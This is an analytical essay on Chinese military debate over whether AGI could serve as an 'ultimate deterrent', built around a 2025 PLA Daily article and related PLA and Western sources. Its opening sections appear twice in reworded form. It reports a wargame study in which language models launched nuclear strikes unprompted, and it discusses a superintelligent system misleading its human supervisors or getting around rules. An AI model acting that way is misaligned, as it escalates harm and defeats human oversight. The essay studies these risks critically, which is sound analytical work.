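# Can an AGI serve as the "ultimate deterrent"? The Chinese military debate on human judgment in nuclear and strategic deterrence

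## What do deterrence and AGI mean in Chinese military writing?

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the early Cold War, and it has always involved people. Leaders make the threats, officers judge whether a warning is real, and someone at the top would have to order the retaliation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), asked whether AGI would become the "ultimate deterrent", meaning one so powerful that nobody can use it. Editors vet what PLA Daily prints, but an article there is not necessarily policy.

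The Chinese word for deterrence has a broader meaning than the English one, and the Chinese term for AGI may be narrower than its English equivalent.

### How deterrence works

On paper the logic fits in one line. A threat deters when

p × C > G

where G is what the attacker hopes to gain, C is the damage the defender threatens to do in return, and p is how likely the attacker thinks it is that the defender will go through with it. Strategists call p the credibility of the threat.

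Suppose a country wants an island that its neighbour holds, and values it at 10 on some scale. The neighbour threatens retaliation that would do damage of 100 on the same scale. If the attacker sees a one-in-twenty chance that the neighbour would carry out the threat, its expected loss is 5, and attacking looks worthwhile. If it sees a one-in-five chance, its expected loss is 20, and it doesn't attack.

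Now suppose that the neighbour has only twenty missiles, all parked in the open at known sites. An attacker could avoid retaliation by destroying all twenty in a surprise strike. The neighbour knows this, so it has a strong reason to fire before it loses them. Both sides then have a motive to start a war that neither may want. If the neighbour moves the missiles into tunnels, so that five would survive any attack, that motive disappears for both sides. The neighbour can wait because it now has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Mutual assured destruction means that each side can destroy the other even after absorbing the worst possible attack.

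The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a textbook for senior officers, teaches a similar scheme. Its chapter on strategic deterrence lists three elements: strength, determination and the transmission of information. Without determination, the enemy doubts that the strength will be used, and neither element deters an enemy who doesn't know about it. The third element is hard to reconcile with military secrecy. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, that a state has to disclose something about its weapons and its plans for using them, or it gets no deterrent value from the money it spent.

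The university adds that deterrence works only if both sides reason in the same or a similar way, for instance because both want to avoid war and limit their losses. This condition matters a good deal when machines are involved. Deterrence tends to fail against a decision-maker who will gamble everything regardless of losses, so the university advises studying the psychology and habits of the particular people on the other side. My arithmetic above doesn't account for this, because I assumed an opponent who weighs losses.

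## What do deterrence and AGI mean in Chinese military writing?

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the early Cold War, and people have always been part of it. Leaders make the threats, officers judge whether a warning is real, and someone at the top would have to order the retaliation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. In January 2025 PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), asked whether AGI would become the "ultimate deterrent", meaning one so powerful that nobody can use it. Editors vet what PLA Daily prints, but an article there is not necessarily policy.

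The Chinese word for deterrence has a broader meaning than the English one, and the Chinese term for AGI may imply a less capable system than the English term does.

### How deterrence works

On paper the logic fits in one line. A threat deters when

p × C > G

where G is what the attacker hopes to gain, C is the damage the defender threatens to do in return, and p is how likely the attacker thinks it is that the defender will go through with it. Strategists call p the credibility of the threat.

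Suppose a country wants an island that its neighbour holds, and values it at 10 points. The neighbour threatens retaliation that would inflict a loss of 100. If the country thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that the neighbour will retaliate, its expected loss is 5, less than the island's value, so attacking seems worthwhile. If it thinks the chance is one in five, the expected loss rises to 20 and it doesn't attack.

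Now suppose the neighbour's threat rests entirely on twenty nuclear missiles at known sites in the open. A surprise strike could destroy all twenty, so the attacker can avoid retaliation by shooting first. The neighbour knows this and has a strong reason to fire before it loses the missiles. Both sides then have a motive to start a nuclear war, even if neither wants one. If the neighbour moves the missiles into tunnels, so that five survive whatever the attacker does, that motive largely goes away. The neighbour can now wait, because it has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. When each side can destroy the other even after taking the worst blow, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction.

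Chinese officers learn a similar scheme from the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a textbook for senior officers. Its chapter on strategic deterrence lists three elements: strength, determination and the transmission of information. Strength without the will to use it leaves the enemy doubtful, and neither deters an enemy that doesn't know about them. The need to transmit information can conflict with military secrecy. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China, that a state has to disclose something about its weapons and its plans for using them, or it gets no deterrent value from the money it spent.

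The university adds that deterrence works only if both sides reason in the same or a similar way, for instance because both want to avoid war and limit their losses. This condition matters a good deal once machines are involved. Deterrence tends to fail against a decision-maker who will gamble everything regardless of the losses, so the university advises studying the psychology and habits of the particular people on the other side. The island calculation leaves this out because it assumes an opponent who weighs losses.

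The textbook also acknowledges that nuclear weapons are so destructive that a state can hardly use them in a real war, and that a threat to use them becomes less believable once the enemy can retaliate in kind. In the terms above, C is enormous but p shrinks, because carrying out the threat may amount to suicide. The university rates conventional deterrence as more credible because it is easier to control and less likely to end in catastrophe.

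### Weishe

The Chinese word translated as "deterrence" is *weishe* (威慑). In Western theory, deterrence means using threats to stop an adversary from doing something. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found the field, distinguished it from "compellence", which means using threats to make an adversary do something. Dean Cheng, an American analyst of the Chinese military, points out that *weishe* covers both. He cites the PLA's encyclopedia, which gives the aim of a *weishe* strategy as "to compel an opponent to submit".

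The 2020 textbook supports Cheng's account. The PLA National Defense University says strategic deterrence has two basic functions, to stop the opponent from doing something and to force the opponent to do what it must, and treats both as ways of bending the opponent to one's will. The methods it teaches range from leaders' speeches and weapons displays to jamming an enemy's satellites and carrying out small "cautionary" strikes on isolated targets. In the PLA's vocabulary, even a missile strike can count as deterrence if its purpose is to frighten the enemy out of going further, whereas most English speakers would call it a use of force.

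Daniel Rice argues in *Understanding Weishe* (2025) that analysts cause confusion when they sort Chinese conduct into Western categories, and that they should start from the Chinese concept. That seems right as a rule for reading, but it doesn't show that China is more coercive than other powers, since the United States also compels others and uses a different word for it. The university says that China uses *weishe* only in self-defence and that the United States uses it for hegemony, but one would expect a Chinese military textbook to say so. The breadth of the word matters for AGI because "ultimate deterrent" suggests defence in English, while an ultimate *weishe* could equally be a means of making other countries give way.

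### China's nuclear forces

China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that civilian leaders set this policy, that the military cannot change it, and that even civilian leaders would find it hard to drop because it goes back to Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. But the Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power.

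A country that plans to strike only in retaliation needs nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, and for decades China made do with few of them. Its force is now growing fast. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 warheads. Choi (2026), in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reported the same figure from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but this is weak confirmation because Hans Kristensen has long worked on both estimates. The number is uncertain because Kristensen and colleagues can reach it only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, and their search of commercial satellite images found no widespread loading of missiles there.

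The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size of the force has depended on who the leadership sees as its main adversary, and that this adversary has changed. Many in Washington instead see the buildup as a rapid push for parity with the United States. The projections fit Zhang's reading at least as well, since even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure the Pentagon has stopped repeating, would be less than half of today's American stockpile.

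The Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that runs the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping, commands China's nuclear forces. China normally stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. The Chinese government said in an April 2026 report that the CMC would order a higher state of alert if the country came under nuclear threat, partly to warn the enemy, and that a counterstrike would follow an attack. Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues divide this process into six stages, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order. Even at the highest alert level, base commanders may fire only on a formal order from the CMC.

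The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards what Chinese texts call an "early warning counterstrike", known in English as launch on warning, which means firing back after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. China has been building early-warning satellites and practising this kind of launch. Kristensen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove a formal change of posture, because a state might want to be able to launch quickly without planning to do so on warning alone. If China did adopt launch on warning, the decision to retaliate would rest on an interpretation of sensor data made within minutes, rather than on an actual explosion.

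### What Chinese writers mean by AGI

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), literally "general artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so a Chinese official who calls for progress in *tongyong rengong zhineng* may want a machine that matches the human mind, or just software that both a hospital and a steelworks can use. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three English translations, with the choice depending on context.

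Specialists disagree about which reading should be the default, sometimes within the same research centre. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI. They have gone through thousands of Chinese documents and find that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Yet a CSET translator's note uses "general purpose AI", on the grounds that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI and not something that resembles human cognition.

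These positions are less opposed than they look. A term's origin doesn't determine how a ministry uses it decades later, and some definitions fit both positions. For example, Lu (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, reason and adapt across domains.

The dispute matters because much of the evidence about China's ambitions comes from policy documents that contain this phrase. Matthew Johnson argued in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) that the party-state regards general intelligence as both attainable and necessary. He pointed to state-built computing centres and to the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty. The Alibaba remark is unambiguous, but it reflects a company's ambition, and a government that only wanted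 useful AI everywhere would also build computing centres.

China's five-year plan for 2026–30 does not settle what China means by AGI. It promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national plan, but notes that "explore" is cautious wording. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant objected that a 2017 government plan had already used the phrase and that "general-purpose" is a better translation. Another replied that a five-year plan commits state resources in a way the 2017 document did not. Both could be right, in which case China has committed resources to a goal, but the term it uses still doesn't show how ambitious that goal is.

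The term's meaning is easier to establish in the PLA Daily article, which spells out the Chinese term once and then uses "AGI" in Latin letters throughout. An editor's note also describes intelligence on a par with that of humans. In other Chinese texts, the reader has to check what the term means each time.

Chinese military writing about AI is usually about "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war shaped by AI, and most of it is not about AGI or nuclear weapons. The PLA sees intelligentized war as the next stage of modern war, after a mechanized stage of engines and armour and an informatized stage of sensors and networks. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) reads the 2020 textbook as making it the dominant picture of future conflict, with AI used more to speed up centralised command than to delegate decisions. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new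 five-year plan prioritises this transition, with an emphasis on AI, networks, and unmanned and autonomous systems.

In 2020, the PLA's theory of deterrence did not treat AI as a deterrent in its own right. The PLA National Defense University told officers to concentrate on nuclear, conventional, space, information and "people's war" deterrence, which relies on the prospect of a whole population mobilised against an invader. It included AI among the technologies that have given people's war "new vigor and vitality".

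### Having an AGI and handing it the decision

"Can an AGI deter?" can mean two things. It can mean that a country's enemies hold back because the country has an AGI, which might design better weapons, break codes or find hidden submarines, while human leaders still make every decision about war. Or it can mean that the AGI itself does the deterring, by making some of those decisions. Having an AGI is separate from letting a machine control weapons. A president could have the most capable AI and keep it out of launch decisions, and a government with no AGI could still connect its missiles to a crude automatic trigger.

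Possession and delegation also affect different parts of the calculation. Possession mostly changes what each side can do to the other, including the damage it can threaten, the gains it can deny, and perhaps the number of enemy missiles that would survive a first strike. Delegation mostly changes p, the enemy's belief that retaliation will come, and the chance of retaliation by mistake, so a good answer to one question settles little about the other.

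An AGI put in charge of deterrence would have to judge threats, signal and bargain, as well as decide whether to retaliate, because the moment of launch is a small part of what the PLA means by deterrence. Under the PLA National Defense University's guidance, officers must judge when an opponent is still weighing its options, since that is the best time to apply pressure. They must send a message that the opponent will understand correctly, including where the line is and what it would get for backing down. They adjust the pressure as the opponent responds and keep some room for manoeuvre in case of surprises. If deterrence fails, they must recognise this and move to actual combat, a step that the university calls a qualitative change and warns against taking blindly or in haste.

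## What did the PLA Daily article of January 2025 argue?

The phrase "ultimate deterrent" comes from "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on page 7 of PLA Daily for 21 January 2025. One of its five parts is about deterrence, and in it Rong and Hu raise more questions than they answer. Most English readers know the article from a five-sentence summary by Morris and Gao (2025) in *PLA Watch #1*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The summary is more definite than the original and omits half of its most interesting problem, whether a state could let an AGI open fire.

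### The authors and the newspaper

Both authors were at the College of Joint Operations of the PLA National Defense University, which trains the military's most senior commanders and produced the 2020 textbook on strategy. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, which officers use to play out a campaign against a simulated enemy. He has written more than ten books, and Xi Jinping signed the order awarding him a military merit citation. By 2020 his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform, though some listeners were presumably ordered to listen.

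The article ran in the Military Forum section, under a standing banner with Xi's instruction to study military affairs, war and fighting. It was part of a column for officers called "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare", which had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. The Xinhua news agency and Guangming Daily, another state newspaper, put copies online.

The column's editor, Ye Chaoyang, added an afterword that is calmer than the article. Ye cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually. Ye writes that each time people think they have covered 90 percent of the road to general AI, they look back and find they have barely passed 10 percent.

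### Five questions about war

Rong and Hu arrange the article under five questions:

- Is AGI merely an "enabling" technology? Many people, they report, think that large AI models can only make existing weapons work better, and will disappoint as cyber weapons did. Rong and Hu disagree where AGI is concerned, mainly because it would speed up science and technology in general.
- Will AGI make war disappear? The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars start when states misjudge each other's strength or will, so better information might prevent them. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would reduce such errors, but they expect it to bring new ones, because it is opaque and nobody has experience of using it.
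- Will AGI be the ultimate deterrent? They raise a series of doubts and give no verdict.
- Will AGI change the nature of war? It may change the form, they answer, even to the point where machines do all the fighting. War would still mean forcing an enemy to submit, and "human nature" would still be at the heart of it.
- Will AGI overturn the theory of war? A language model can reinterpret the military classics and even come up with views of its own. But war is also a practical science, and they say AGI cannot grasp the practical side.

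The article is less careful about what AGI is. The editor's note equates it with human-level intelligence, but Rong and Hu at one point treat today's large models as a preview of AGI, and later call large language models "a representative form" of it. They also describe AGI's behaviour in the present tense, as though someone had observed it. This matters for the deterrence passage because the only experiment they cite there used ordinary language models. A flaw in those models might disappear or get worse in a more capable system, and Rong and Hu don't argue for either outcome.

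### The deterrence passage

Rong and Hu begin by defining deterrence as a state keeping enough capability to intimidate an adversary and stop it from overreaching. Their own university's textbook uses *weishe* more broadly, to include forcing an opponent to do something. The article's example of an "ultimate" deterrent, one too powerful to use, is nuclear deterrence under mutual assured destruction.

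AGI is an odd candidate for "ultimate deterrent". Any use of nuclear weapons risks catastrophe, but a country could use an AGI every day to plan supply convoys or look for submarines. In discussing whether war will disappear, Rong and Hu themselves write that AGI, unlike nuclear, biological and chemical technology, has a low threshold for use and spreads easily. Something that many countries own and find easy to use is close to the opposite of an ultimate deterrent as they define it, a problem they don't mention. The comparison could still work if it applied only to an extreme use of AGI, such as putting it in charge of a whole arsenal, and the rest of the passage does move toward that reading.

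They then claim that "human nature" (*renxing*, 人性), which war will never lack, ultimately decides outcomes. They keep the term in quotation marks throughout and explain it only in the next part of the article, as something determined by culture, history, behaviour and values that AI can hardly reproduce in full.

Human nature could matter on either side of a threat, because the leaders being threatened have to feel afraid and the leaders who made the threat have to decide whether to carry it out. Putting an AGI in charge removes human nature only from the side making the threat. The enemy's leaders would still be people, and they might fear a machine more than a rival government. So even if human nature does decide wars, that doesn't mean a machine can't deter anyone.

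Rong and Hu next ask whether AGI, without the considerations of human nature, would become a fearsome deterrent. A reader can take this as doubt that AGI could deter, on the grounds that deterrence needs people, or as worry that AGI would be terrifying because nothing human would hold it back. The text that follows fits the worry at least as well as the doubt. They write that AGI is fast, lacks empathy and executes decisively, and that this compresses the room for strategic manoeuvre "to an extreme degree".

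Rong and Hu don't explain how the compression works, but it is easy to imagine. Two navies might be facing each other near a disputed island when one sinks the other's patrol boat by mistake. A human government might wait a day to find out what happened. An AGI with authority to retaliate could hit back within seconds, before the government at fault knew about the mistake. Empathy might help a commander recognise panic or error in what looks like an attack, and hesitation, which officers usually regard as a fault, would leave time for a phone call. This is plausible, but Rong and Hu offer no historical case in which either prevented escalation.

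Rong and Hu also argue that because nobody has practical experience with AGI on the battlefield, it is hard to assess accurately and easy to overestimate what an adversary can do. Analysts can look for missile silos in satellite photographs, but an AGI is software, and much of what it can do may be invisible until someone uses it. Rong and Hu don't say why analysts would overestimate an adversary's AGI rather than underestimate it. Perhaps they assume, reasonably, that military planners prepare for the worst.

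Overestimating an opponent's AGI could prevent an attack or provoke one. If an attacker believes that the defender's AGI can do more damage than it really can, the attacker expects a greater loss and holds back. But if the defender wrongly believes that the attacker's AGI has located all its missiles, the defender has a reason to fire them before losing them.

### Who may fire

Most importantly, Rong and Hu ask whether people should stay "in the loop", with full oversight of autonomous weapons, or "out of the loop", leaving the weapons fully autonomous. They argue that if the military doesn't give AGI the authority to fire, the deterrent effect will be "greatly diminished", but if it does, machines will decide matters of human life and death in which they have no stake.

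Withholding authority from the machine is a strategic problem because it makes the threat less effective. The first objection to granting authority is moral, and would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. The article then adds a practical objection, citing a wargame study in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" from a neutral posture.

Rong and Hu give no reason for thinking that a deterrent would lose much of its force if people kept control of firing. The claim isn't obvious, since nuclear deterrence, which they take as their model, relies on human leaders to give the order, and they still call it ultimate. Their claim makes most sense if the enemy fears AGI for its speed and lack of hesitation, because requiring a human to approve each shot would remove both. It makes less sense if the enemy fears what an AGI can find out or invent, since a country would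 keep those advantages even if humans controlled all firing.

The article is also about "intelligent weapons" in general. Nuclear weapons come up in the definition and in the wargame, but Rong and Hu never discuss giving an AGI control of China's nuclear missiles. They also don't apply the dilemma to Chinese nuclear command, though a reader might naturally do so because the article uses nuclear deterrence as the standard for an ultimate deterrent.

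Rong and Hu end the passage by asking whether people could supervise AGI at all if it one day surpassed them, as it may. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent. They also refer to unnamed research teams who believe people may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. If that is right, requiring a person to approve every shot offers little protection, because the system could mislead the person or get around the rule.

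Hinton's remark is suggestive but weaker than it sounds, because there are few cases of any kind to learn from, and none in which the less intelligent party designed the more intelligent one. Presidents also give orders to generals and scientists smarter than they are, who mostly obey, although the gap in intelligence is small and both sides are human. Rong and Hu don't discuss any of this. They call the matter worthy of deep reflection and move on to the nature of war.

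The passage mixes arguments about having an AGI with arguments about obeying one. The point about overestimating rivals applies to any country known to have an AGI, whoever controls its weapons. Speed, lack of empathy and decisive execution reduce the room for manoeuvre only if the AGI makes decisions, or if people approve its advice without really checking it. Loss of control could happen whether or not the AGI makes decisions, since a sufficiently capable system might cause harm even if nobody had given it a weapon. So a reader could accept everything Rong and Hu say against giving an AGI control of weapons and still think that having one would deter rivals.

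### How the summary changed the argument

In Morris and Gao's version, the authors argue that deterrence relies at its core on human judgment, "an element absent in AGI". But the Chinese term they translate as human judgment is *renxing*, which means human nature. The usual Chinese word for judgment is *panduan* (判断).

The difference affects what would count as an answer to the objection. Judgment is an ability, and an AGI by definition has abilities at least as broad as a person's, so a good enough machine would meet the objection. Human nature in Rong and Hu's sense comes from culture, history and values, and a cleverer machine wouldn't necessarily have any more of it. Replacing "human nature" with "judgment" turns a claim about what machines are into a claim about how well they perform. That claim is easier to test and may be the better argument, but it isn't quite the one in PLA Daily.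 "Absent" is also stronger than the original, which says that human nature would be very difficult for AI to replicate fully.

Morris and Gao also list "rigid decision-making" among AGI's faults, whereas the article describes AGI as executing decisively. A rigid system fails to adapt when circumstances change, but a decisive one may adapt and then act without hesitation. Decisiveness strengthens deterrence by making an enemy more confident that retaliation will come, while rigidity makes it more likely that retaliation will come when it shouldn't.

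Morris and Gao also write in their summary that Rong and Hu warn that AGI-controlled weapons might miscalculate threats. But in the deterrence passage, Rong and Hu describe people miscalculating because they can't tell how capable an enemy's AGI is. The closest match to the summary's claim is in the part on whether war will disappear, where Rong and Hu fear that countries will field immature AGI weapons. That part is also a better basis for the concern about crisis stability that Morris and Gao mention in the same sentence. Rong and Hu argue there that AGI favours the attacker, which makes striking first the best defence.

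The biggest omission from Morris and Gao's summary is the claim that the deterrent would be much weaker if AGI had no authority to fire. Morris and Gao do mention the danger of entrusting AGI with deterrence decisions, so someone who read only the summary would take Rong and Hu for straightforward opponents of delegation. They do favor human control later, when they write about the nature of war, but they state it as a general rule for AI and never return to how it would weaken the deterrent.

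Finally, the original is more tentative than Morris and Gao's summary. Its section on deterrence contains five direct questions in three paragraphs, not counting the heading. Some are rhetorical, and a Chinese officer would easily have guessed the preferred answer to whether machines should decide life and death. Still, asking "Can we truly control it?" is not the same as saying "we can't". Morris and Gao were compressing a full page into a few lines, and they conveyed its general mood of doubt accurately. They also link the Chinese discussion to the announcement of o3, a model from the American company OpenAI, but Rong and Hu don't mention any specific model.

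Both texts wrongly attribute the wargame study to Cornell University. Researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern University and the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative wrote the paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They posted it on a preprint website hosted by Cornell, and journalists mistook the host for the author. Rong and Hu seem to have followed the press coverage, which is a little surprising because Hu built wargames professionally. The mistake doesn't affect the finding that some of the models launched nuclear strikes in a neutral setting.

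### Embracing AGI while fearing it

Rong and Hu predict that AGI will disrupt the concept of war far more than engines and armour or computer networks did. They argue that militaries should "boldly embrace it and maintain caution", study it so as not to fall behind, and strengthen oversight. In their last sentence they name two priorities, learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's AGI surprise strike. Their word for the strike, *tuxi* (突袭), is the military term for a sudden attack, so they mean more than an unexpected breakthrough in a rival's laboratory.

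A person can consistently believe that a technology is dangerous and that going without it is more dangerous, as nuclear planners have for decades. But the article's advice is in tension with its own account of how AGI causes wars. Rong and Hu say that an advantage for the attacker rewards whoever strikes first and creates new security dilemmas, in which one side's precautions look like a threat to the other. They also expect gaps between countries to lead some of them to field AGI weapons before they are ready. An officer who finishes the article worried about a surprise strike has a reason to hurry, and so would an American officer who read it.

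The worry was already mutual. In November 2024, two months before the article, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rong and Hu don't mention this recommendation. They predict a new arms race, but attribute it to cheap AGI-enabled equipment, of the kind that small and medium-sized countries began buying after drones proved effective in recent wars.

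Rong and Hu give two reasons for keeping AI under human control. The first, that someone might misuse AI in a moment of passion or impulse, is odd because the passion is human. If human nature is what makes deterrence work, it also makes leaders angry, proud or reckless, and a defence of human command has to account for both. The second, that people train AI and so it will never be free of bias, is easier to follow, although the people who supervise AI have biases too.

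### How much one article proves

The article shows that, by January 2025, two scholars at the PLA's top academy could use the military's own newspaper to tell officers that people might be unable to control AGI. The editors who vet the paper must have found the subject acceptable, and Hu's standing makes it unlikely that this was an eccentric piece they overlooked. But we can't tell from this whether most officers agree, whether anyone on the Central Military Commission read it, or what China's nuclear planners are doing.

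That modest finding is useful because outsiders see so little of the PLA's thinking. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in June 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese effort to build AGI, but he acknowledged that he had no view into the defence sector. The article gives a small glimpse of people in that sector thinking about AGI, but it is not evidence of a programme to build one.

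The article is also less independent of Western debate than it may look. The only thinkers Rong and Hu name are Blainey, Hinton, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and Plato, and the one experiment they cite is American. Chinese officers may share Western worries about AGI partly because they have been reading the same people. This agreement can still help two governments to talk, but it shouldn't count as separate confirmation that the worries are correct.

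RAND (2026), the American research institute, collected more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals with PLA affiliations, and read them alongside officers' public statements and media reports. A sample of this size can show whether a view is common or rare, which a single article cannot, but it includes only what the writers were willing and able to publish.

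A single article can at least count against sweeping claims about what the PLA thinks. Six days after Rong and Hu's article appeared, Takagi (2025) asked in an American military journal, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* Rong and Hu, both PLA professors, had already considered in PLA Daily whether AGI was overhyped, as cyber weapons had been. They rejected that suspicion, but warned that AGI might be too powerful to control.

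### What PLA Daily published afterwards

No known PLA publication has followed up on the deterrence passage. This is weak evidence that the PLA lacks interest, because it doesn't publish its most sensitive discussions. But the newspaper's later essays on AI do differ in emphasis, as they are mostly about how to use AI and rarely discuss whether it might escape control.

The article closest in spirit is Xie Siqiang's *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (2026), a short piece published that September for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, Beijing's annual security conference. Xie, who works at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgments and that out-of-control autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. Xie also recalled an expert's warning at an earlier forum that militarised AI could pose a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. These worries resemble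 those in the January 2025 article. But Xie never mentions AGI, writes in order to praise China's proposals for international rules, and doesn't raise the possibility that human control might weaken a deterrent.

The Military Forum section has become more practical. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, an essay on how intelligentized war changes the way commanders think, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) propose that the human brain handle quality and the machine handle quantity. Algorithms would sift the data and draw up options with odds for each, leaving people free to make strategic judgments, weigh values and think creatively. The machine would also work out the characteristic habits of an enemy's command from its communications. The 2020 textbook treats the study of an opponent's psychology as part of deterrence, so they are giving software part of the "human" side of war, and they show no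 sign of alarm about it.

The first idea that Rong and Hu attacked, that AI merely "enables" existing forces, also persists. PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), or "a brief analysis of how AI enables", calls research into this a key to gaining the advantage in combat. The newspaper's *军规先于算法* (2026), or "military rules come before algorithms", argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only in combination with organisation, tactics and command. This is a fair objection to Rong and Hu, who write as though AGI's disruptive power would come from the technology itself. Li Shuwu's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026) recommends simulations and knowledge databases to help turn military theory into practice, whereas Rong and Hu had asked whether AGI would overturn that theory.

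*作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a later PLA Daily article published on 3 December 2026, discusses how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms and calls human wisdom irreplaceable in decisions about war. It argues that algorithms calculate quickly and recognise patterns, while people understand complex situations, judge values and bear ultimate responsibility. This article does use the word *panduan* (judgment). The line that Morris and Gao attributed to Rong and Hu fits it better, although it discusses algorithms in command and not AGI.

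## Do other Chinese writers think AI strengthens deterrence?

Some do, but they nearly always mean AI that helps people deter. Rong and Hu were troubled by an AGI that makes the decision itself, which the other main Chinese articles barely mention. Those articles are about whether faster analysis, cheaper drones and better sensors make a war between China and the United States more or less likely, and the writers' answers tend to depend on whose AI they have in mind.

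### AI as an aid to deterrence

Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who are affiliated with the PLA, made the case for AI in early 2025 in *Foreign Affairs Review*, a Chinese academic journal. The term "artificial intelligence deterrence" in their title goes further than the 2020 textbook, which didn't treat AI as a deterrent in its own right.

Morris and Gao report that Zhang and Du see AI as a stabilising force because it improves perception, signalling and the speed of decisions. Each could plausibly help deter an attack. Software can sort through far more satellite images than analysts can, which could help a government notice that an opponent is preparing to move. A system trained on the opponent's reactions to past warnings might suggest a warning that the opponent won't misread. Speed matters because if an attacker can take an island in two days and the defender needs four to decide on a response,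 the attacker may reasonably doubt that one will come.

Zhang and Du expect AI to make up for weaknesses in traditional deterrence, particularly when a country faces very different adversaries. Studying each opponent's psychology, as the 2020 textbook advises, takes a lot of work when there are many opponents. They also think AI-generated signals could be crucial to "integrated deterrence", an American term for combining military, economic and diplomatic pressure and coordinating it with allies.

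Much of this comes from Western scholarship. Zhang and Du draw on Alex Wilner and Casey Babb, who wrote about AI and adversarial behaviour in a Dutch yearbook of military studies, and on Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whose 2021 article "The Unavoidable Technology" is about how AI can strengthen nuclear stability. Western readers who find Zhang and Du persuasive may do so partly because the arguments are already familiar.

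Zhang and Du concede that machine-learning models are opaque and that AI may create an "evaluation dilemma", in which adversaries struggle to judge each other's real capabilities. They also concede that AI-enhanced weapons could make striking first more advantageous than holding back. They share Wilner's concern that AI could set off unpredictable chain reactions in a crisis. They want new arms-control mechanisms and want existing ones to cover AI.

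The evaluation dilemma weakens their case more than they seem to admit. AI might help a government explain what its missiles will do, but the AI's own abilities are hard to prove. Speed also has a drawback, since a force that can respond within minutes can attack just as quickly. This leaves a fairly modest claim, that AI can do useful staff work for people trying to deter someone.

### More conventional deterrence, the same nuclear balance

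Jia Zifang and Wang Dong had reached an optimistic conclusion through a different argument in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), an article on how AI affects the form of war. Both are civilians; Jia teaches at China Foreign Affairs University and Wang at Peking University.

Jia and Wang begin with the limits of AI. They argue that neural networks classify data and find correlations, so they do well at tasks with clear rules and measurable values, such as board games and image recognition, but can't evolve directly into AGI. They complain that other scholars confuse science fiction with reality. They also reject the idea that war has entered a new, intelligentized stage, and prefer to call it informatized war with some specialised intelligence added.

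They see AI as an "enabler", mainly of cheap, capable drones. One air-combat program beat experienced pilots in simulations while needing no more computing power than a $35 computer provides. A qualified fighter pilot takes about five years and $3 million to $11 million to train and, unlike a program, cannot be copied. Large numbers of drones could also form a decentralised network that would keep working after losing some of its members.

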